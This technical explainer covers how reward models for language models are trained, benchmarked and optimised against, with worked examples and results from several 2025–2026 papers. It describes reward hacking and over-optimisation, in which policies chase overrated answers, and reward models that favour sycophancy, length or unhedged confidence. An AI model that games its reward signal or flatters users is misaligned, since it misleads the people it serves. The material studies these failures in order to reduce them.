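A cascade can limit the expense by using a fast reranker to cut 50 candidates to ten before a reasoning model reorders them. Reasoning that uses 200 tokens per candidate would cost $2 per 1,000 queries at the same assumed price. *BRIGHT+* offers some support for such short lists. GPT-3.5 reranked only ten candidates but gave the best results with every retriever, and it beat MiniLM by more than five points with two of them.

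## Training and testing a reward model

A reward model scores answers, much as a reranker scores passages. Its usual training loss has the same formula as the pairwise loss for rerankers, but the labels record which of two answers a person preferred.

### From a human choice to a score

People can usually choose the better of two answers more consistently than they can score a single answer on a ten-point scale. Suppose the assistant drafts two answers to the refund question. One quotes the 30-day rule and explains how to claim the money, and the other tells the customer to contact support. An annotator picks the first, and the company stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

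The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between the reward model's scores *r* for two answers into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the annotator's choice as the label:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

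If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives a predicted preference of 69% and a loss of 0.37. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the label is flipped and the loss rises to −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The slope also rises, from 0.31 to 0.69, so the mislabelled pair pushes the scores more than twice as hard as a correctly labelled one would have.

As with the pairwise loss for rerankers, only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 5 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss, so the training data never fix a zero point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the undetermined constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. If a refund answer scores 3 and an answer about exporting invoices scores 1, that is no evidence that the refund answer is better. Best-of-N avoids the problem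 because it only compares answers to the same prompt, but training provides no basis for a rule such as "send any answer that scores above 2".

The gap between two answers' scores reflects how much people agree on which is better. If 69% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is 0.8, however many annotators the company asks. The model also assumes that all answers fit on one scale. If A beats B by 0.8 and B beats C by 0.8, then A must beat C by 1.6, which means that about 83% of people should prefer A to C. If most people prefer C to A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

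Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2* and tested them on the benchmark of the same name to see which training choices matter. The same starting model, with eight billion weights, scored 66.7 after training on 80,000 curated pairs, 63.5 after training on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and 68.2 after training on both. The smaller set was better for safety and staying on topic, and the larger one for factual accuracy. The starting model also mattered. With both datasets, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 and its instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. A second pass through the data sometimes helped, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

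### Ratings, steps and written judgments

A company that wants to know why an answer scored well can collect ratings of separate attributes, such as correctness and brevity, and train the reward model to predict them by regression. If annotators rate correctness at 4 and the model predicts 3.4, the squared error is 0.36. ArmoRM, one of the models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), uses absolute ratings on several objectives. Rating attributes separately takes more annotation per answer than a single choice does, but the company can later change how much brevity counts without collecting new labels.

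Process reward models score each step of a solution. Suppose the assistant works out a partial refund on a $240 annual plan with 11 months left. It divides 240 by 12 to get 20, then multiplies 20 by 11 and offers $210. A label on the whole answer would show only that it is wrong, while step labels would show that the mistake is in the multiplication, which should give 220. People can label the steps, or a language model can finish the solution many times from each step, and the share of correct endings becomes that step's label.

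Some methods derive step scores from labels on whole answers, which requires less labeling, but the resulting models can be poor judges of complete answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a model of this type built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.5 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.1 for the paper's own method. Step scores are most useful for long calculations and agents' action sequences, and less useful for something like a three-sentence support reply, which has few steps to score.

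A generative reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Any capable language model can do this from a prompt. Developers can improve the model with reinforcement learning by rewarding verdicts that match human choices, which requires preference labels but no human-written analyses. Writing the analysis makes these models slower. Many of them also compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, so finding the best of ten answers in a knockout tournament takes nine comparisons.

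Developers can give such a model a rubric, a list of criteria to judge one by one, and combine the results with a fixed rule. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the judging model choose from a library of rubrics, reference answers and programs that check facts or run code. Simply pasting such material into the prompt lowered a 27-billion-weight judge's average over three benchmarks from 83.9 to 81.0. The same judge averaged 86.2 when it was given written instructions on what to consult and when.

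### Where a program cannot check the answer

For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the answer with a known result or run the tests, and such a reward has no learned biases to exploit. But Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call learning from human preferences indispensable for subjective tasks and others without a checkable answer. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model raised an eight-billion-weight policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 26.5 to 60.2, but left its score on a 2025 mathematics competition almost unchanged (67.6 before, 67.2 after).

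Many tasks need both kinds of reward. A program can check that a support reply stays under 120 words and that the refund amount matches the billing record, but not whether the explanation is clear or the tone suits an annoyed customer. Chen and colleagues used their mixed system as the reward to train a policy to follow instructions. The policy averaged 45.9 over three tests, compared with 44.7 for the closest earlier method, which used the same training data. The gain is small, and there was none on one of the three tests.

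### Length, style and agreement with the user

Annotators often prefer the longer answer, sometimes because it is better and sometimes because it looks more thorough. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from earlier work showing that the longer answer was chosen 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

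RM-Bench, a widely used test, measures the effect using right and wrong answers that are each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullets. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs. The first row of the table shows a reward model that Wang and colleagues built from Gemma 2 9B, and the other two rows show the same model after different versions of their fix. The figures are percentages.

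| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The original model did worse than chance on Hard pairs. Patterning, the method used to fix this, estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. It then calculates weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, and retrains the model with them. The 15-target version does this separately for five types of prompt. It was developed after the first version caused performance to collapse on safety prompts that the model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced the collapse to a small group of training pairs.

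The weights were chosen using RM-Bench losses, so the RewardBench 2 column is the more independent check, and both versions' scores fell there. Much of the gain on Hard pairs also came from sacrificing performance on Easy pairs.

Developers who try to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can overcorrect and make it prefer short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with three answers each: a wrong answer, a concise right answer of about 171 words and a padded right answer of about 477 words. An older model picked the right answer far more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, preferred concise answers and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one.

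Hedging also lowers scores. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers cut the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five gave higher scores to wrong answers when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain even when it is uncertain.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the model's final vectors over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each answer's vector *h* before the output layer computed the score:

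$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (1, 0), then *h*′ is (0, 4). The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It was much less effective against sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and against a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Neither of these biases seems to correspond to a single direction.

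A reward model can learn to reward sycophancy even when the instructions used to generate its training preferences discourage it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a rubric-based reward model to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The fitted model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the rubric listed sycophancy as a separate item, the researchers could replace that weight with a penalty. After this change, policies shifted their assessment of a text less when the user said they liked or disliked it, including for types of text absent from training.

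Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Fein's, trained a three-billion-weight policy with a leading reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of the answer. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident in its wording and less accurate on open trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

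A test on a fixed set of answers would miss this problem, because it appears only in the answers the policy learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published fixes for reward-model or preference bias and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this problem. They recommend applying a corrected reward model to at least two policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

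### What RewardBench 2 measures

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The last column shows the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model when Malik and colleagues published the benchmark.

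| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as the request warrants | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question the user asked | 98.4 |
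| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

A prompt in Ties might ask for a colour of the rainbow. Scores of 2.0 for "red", 1.7 for "green" and 0.9 for "brown" are good, because both right answers beat the wrong one by more than they differ from each other.

The overall score, here 84.1, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Focus prompt. The small domains also contribute to a margin of error of roughly two points either way. Some papers split each prompt into three separate pairs, which gives much higher scores. If the pairs were independent, a model that chose correctly in each pair 92% of the time would beat all three wrong answers only 78% of the time.

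The highest scores have changed little since 2025. In March 2026, Fein and colleagues still listed the same Skywork model as the leader. In June, Chen and colleagues reported slightly higher scores for Skill-RM.

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted as a judge | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
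| Skill-RM with extra evidence for each example | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |

The difference between 84.1 and 85.0 is within the margin of error. Skill-RM needs a model three times as large, which has to generate text and consult its resources, while Skywork needs only one pass. But Skywork's lead does not hold on every task. On a benchmark that ranks answers by how well they follow detailed instructions, Skywork's rank correlation with the reference order was only 0.13, compared with 0.52 for Skill-RM.

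### Does a high score predict a better assistant?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 largely predicts how well it selects answers in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model with eight billion weights, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. They deliberately chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between. A company whose assistant is already good can therefore expect a smaller benefit from best-of-N and a weaker correlation.

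The link to results after reinforcement learning is much weaker. The team used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The table groups the 17 results.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
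| Tulu base, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, a 19-point increase in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, while the reward model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and final policy score is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.7 without the three models that had reversed labels.

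The negative correlation reflects which models the reward models were built on. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training, yet reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at picking from 16 answers and among the worst when used for PPO. The gap persisted when the team loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

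Malik and colleagues do not establish the cause, but a bias they measured separately may contribute. Reward models tend to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do. Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the policy already generates, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards text that the reward model was not trained to score. The size of the score gaps also matters, because doubling every score leaves the ranking and the accuracy unchanged but, as Lamparth and colleagues note, makes reinforcement learning push the policy harder.

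The practical advice for a company training its own policy is to apply the best reward model's data and training settings to a copy of that policy, rather than reuse the reward model's weights. The training data should include prompts like those the company will use in reinforcement learning.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models generate written reasons for their judgements, and these can be tested too. Lai and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, scored 74.7%. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B showed over-optimisation, as its reward kept rising while its test results collapsed.

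The reward models' written reasons explain part of the difference. In one example from the paper, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for each pair of replies, then checked whether each reward model's reasons matched it. When the models picked the better reply on HelpSteer3, their reasons failed this check 40% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B.

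They then trained reward models that earned a reward only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. The table compares these with models rewarded for the verdict alone. The last column shows the average test score of an eight-billion-weight policy after training with each reward model. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

| Reward model | Right verdict | Right verdict and reasons | Policy after training |
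|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for both | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for both | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Across the six models in the table and RRM-32B, verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the policy's performance, while the stricter measure had a correlation of 0.95. The results on two other benchmarks were similar. But much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.90.

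Checking the reasons caught the one reward model that ruined the policy trained on it, which is a good argument for doing it. The evidence that it ranks ordinary reward models much better is weak. The measure also partly reflects agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches.

### When people want different things

Bradley–Terry training merges everyone's choices into one score. Suppose 60% of customers prefer a two-line answer and 40% prefer step-by-step instructions. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in favour of the short answer. Best-of-N then always picks the short answer, so 40% of customers get the style they like less. More data from the same customers would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

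*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well reward models account for individual users' preferences. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted to know. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer fairly high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria, answers that covered the list averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and those that avoided it about 1.5.

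The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject, and Skywork's 8B model in 67% to 72%. Guessing gives 50%. The test gave the models no information about the user, so they could only go by what people in general would want. The preferred answers had somewhat higher marks for general helpfulness, which probably made the task easier. Larger models were not reliably better. InternLM2's 20-billion-weight reward model did worse than its 7-billion-weight version on all three subjects.

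Adding the user's past questions to the input made the reward models worse, because their training had not included such histories. Using a separate model to first turn the history into a short list of the user's likely preferences reversed the decline and often gave better results than using no history. A company can do something similar by stating in the prompt that the customer is, for example, an accountant who has asked for brief answers, and then collecting preferences with that description in place.

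Ma and colleagues also claim that their benchmark predicts well how a reward model performs in use. Its rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, higher than those of two earlier personalised benchmarks. But the comparison included only six reward models, so correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Choosing a reward model

The choice depends mainly on whether the company will use the scores to pick answers or to train a policy.

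1. **List what a program can check.** Word limits, plan names and refund amounts need no reward model. The learned score should cover only what remains, such as clarity and tone.

2. **Shortlist by domain.** For a support assistant, the factuality and precise-instruction results on RewardBench 2 are more relevant than the overall average. A scorer that needs one pass, such as Skywork's 8B model, is a sensible baseline, and a generative judge has to beat it by enough to justify the extra cost and delay.

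3. **Test on the company's own answers.** Two annotators can compare about 400 pairs of answers from the current assistant. At 75% accuracy, that leaves a margin of error of about four points. Their agreement with each other shows how much accuracy is realistic to expect.

4. **Change one thing at a time.** Take 100 pairs with a clear right answer and make the right one longer, then hedged, then plainer in format. Add a version of the prompt in which the customer insists on the wrong answer. A reward model that often changes its choice will pass the same bias on. Simple counts of characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses, help to find biases that nobody thought to test.

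5. **For best-of-N, compare the picks.** Generate 16 answers to each of 200 real questions and have people compare the reward model's pick with a random one from the same 16, without knowing which is which. If the picks win only about half the time, the extra generations are wasted.

6. **For reinforcement learning, train a reward model from a copy of the policy.** Use the best recipe on the shortlist, then do short training runs with two or three candidates. People and program checks should judge the resulting policies, since each reward model will favour the policy trained on its own scores.

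## Optimising a language model against a reward model

Some answers get high scores from a reward model because they are good, and others because the model overrates them. Its errors therefore do not average out to zero over the highest-scoring answers, even if they do over all the answers a policy could write. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both search for high scores, so they find the overrated answers too. Over-optimisation begins when scores keep rising but true quality levels off or falls.

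### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the support assistant drafts four answers to the refund question, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error.

| Draft | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.9 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The reward model's errors average zero, but best-of-4 still picks B. B is worse than A, and its true quality is 0.9 points below its score.

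If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

where all values are measured from their averages. When quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, only half of a high score is real. The best of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25, while a perfect scorer would find an answer with an average quality of 1.77.

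With errors of this kind, a larger N still improves the chosen answer, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls only if some rare answers are badly overrated. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score, and that these answers are of average quality. The chance that such an answer is among the candidates, and therefore wins, is 1.6% for N = 16 and 63% for N = 1,000. The expected gain in quality drops from about 1.2 to 0.8, even though the larger search generates more than 60 times as many answers.

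### Measuring the distance from the starting policy

The usual measure of how hard a system has optimised is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To compute the KL divergence, divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the natural log, and average over the answers the new policy writes. Suppose the starting policy gives a short reply half the time and a detailed one half the time, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is 0. A KL budget is an upper limit on the divergence.

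Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone, but the answers that reach the user still have a different distribution from the policy's ordinary answers. Its divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69.

### The founding experiment

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes far more human judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the humans with a "gold" reward model of six billion weights, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion weights against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO.

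The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation cancels the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.0 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4 and an N of about 150. By N = 60,000, the gain would have fallen to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

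The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion weights. Larger ones gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for a new model. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the data made a substantial difference, but training on the same data four times instead of once did not.

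A policy with six billion weights gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy because it started with a higher gold score. Its score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, so it did not over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL budget that suits one method can't be used to set the budget for the other. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

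The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data. It leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want, which can arise, for instance, when annotators prefer answers that merely look thorough.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They prove that no method, however it uses the data, can improve the average true quality by more than

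$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

- σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible answers. If all answers are about equally good, there is little to gain.
- *K* is the KL budget.
- *M* is the number of comparisons in the preference data.
- *p* is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt. It stands in for how much the comparisons made for some prompts help with others.

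The limit is the smaller of the two terms. With *p* = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the data term is ln 601, or 6.4, so increasing the KL budget raises the limit only up to 6.4. The limit rises slowly with more data, as the table shows.

| Comparisons | Data term | Largest possible gain | N at which best-of-N uses up this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ | About 165 |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ | About 1,600 |
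| 3,000,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ | About 16,000 |

The proof models the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ. For a given prompt, each answer is a candidate with probability *p*, and the starting policy picks among the candidates without regard to quality. Two separate arguments limit the gain Δ.

The KL argument uses a standard inequality. For any quantity *f*, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of *e*^*f* under the old one. Aouad and colleagues take *f* to be *t* times the chosen answer's quality above the mean, for any positive number *t*. Under the starting policy that quality is an ordinary normal draw, for which the logarithm is at most *t*²σ²/2. Dividing by *t* gives

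$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

The data argument uses the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected quality of the best candidate for the prompt that appears in the comparisons. On average, at most 2*pM* candidates do. The same kind of calculation shows that the best of them exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

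Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes close to the limit. It compares every pair within a fixed group of about √(2*M*) answers, ranks the group, and picks the best candidate from as large a random subset as the KL budget allows. As the data and the budget grow, with *p* fixed, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. This guarantee requires *p*√(2*M*) to be at least 4, but in the worked case it is 0.77. With *p* = 0.001, reaching 4 would take eight million comparisons. A real system may therefore fall well short of the 3.6σ limit.

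To test how the gain depends on the data, the team used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The training data had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the smallest training set used two of those prompts. The team then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any N.

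The theory predicts that this peak follows *a* + *b*√(ln *M*). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. It explained between 94.7% and 99.2% with larger proxies, with noisy labels (about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference), and with a method that approximates reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled answers.

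A curve based on plain ln *M* fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, at 99.0%. The square root was significantly better only in the noise-free tests with the two larger proxies. The results are therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Every increase in data also added prompts, so the results do not show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve.

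Several assumptions of the theory don't hold in practice. True quality was not normally distributed for any of the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. More importantly, the theory treats answers outside the comparisons as unknown, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises to new answers. In the experiment, every test answer was new. The number *p* has to represent all of this generalisation, and a company can't measure it directly. The company can still use the formula to adjust the KL budget, adding about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in data.

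The bound also levels off but never falls, because a method that used the data perfectly could leave spare budget unused. It explains why gains stop, but quality declines because of errors in real reward models.

### Why accuracy is not enough for training

Suppose two reward models rank three answers to a refund question in the same order, but one scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the other scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Best-of-3 picks the same answer with either model. Reinforcement learning, however, raises an answer's probability according to how far its score is above the average. The top answer is 0.4 above the average with the first model and 0.02 above it with the second, so the second model gives a training signal only a twentieth as strong.

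Multiplying the second model's scores by 20 would solve this problem, and developers commonly put scores on a standard scale. But even on a standard scale, a reward model can separate answers well in general while giving nearly equal scores to the ones a particular policy tends to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. It proves that the minimum training time for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

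In their main experiment, another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and a public dataset. They built a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these six models after scaling their scores to a common range.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
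|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. This advantage can reverse with longer training, because the policy's quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may fall.

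After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated with the variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's answers at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation partly reflects the squeezed model, which the team designed to be accurate and slow. They are no reason to prefer an inaccurate reward model. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policy.

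The best public reward model also differed from policy to policy, because the variance of a reward model's scores depends on what the policy writes. This finding by Razin and colleagues may help explain why scores on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 predict best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results. Before a training run, a company can sample ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts from its own policy and compare candidate reward models on score variance as well as accuracy.

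### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to limit the KL divergence, either by stopping early or by subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better than early stopping, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Limiting the divergence takes little computation, but too strict a limit prevents real improvements, so the company has to find the right level by measurement. For best-of-N, it can repeat the blind comparison used to choose a reward model, with picks from 4, 16 and 64 answers to each question.

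An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. In the earlier example with equal variation in quality and error, averaging five models with independent errors would raise the gain from best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.61. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the gain reaches only 1.40. Reward models trained on the same preferences share errors, such as scoring long answers too highly. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, with the claim in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Running five models also takes five times as much compute as running one.

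Cautious scoring lowers an answer's score when the models in the ensemble disagree about it. Suppose three models score one answer 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 and another 5.0, 2.5 and 1.8. The average favours the second answer, while the lowest score favours the first. Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved for a simple class of reward models that a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers. However, cautious scoring also rejects good answers that are unusual, and it still misses any error that all the models share.

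Fresh preference data address the cause more directly, because people judge the answers that the current policy writes. The reinforcement-learning curve predicts that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, gives an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. Going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to 16. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, but did not test it.

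More direct evidence comes from Razin and colleagues' table, where training on the policy's own answers instead of the dataset's doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's answers by seven points. A mixture with 75% of the policy's answers kept nearly all of both increases and was ten points more accurate on the dataset's answers. The drawback is the price of labelling. At an assumed 50 cents per comparison, four rounds of 5,000 comparisons cost $10,000.

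Programmatic checks have no learned errors and, once written, take almost no compute to run. However, they miss anything they weren't written to test. Chen and colleagues built a mixed reward with such checks, and it improved the policy only slightly.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

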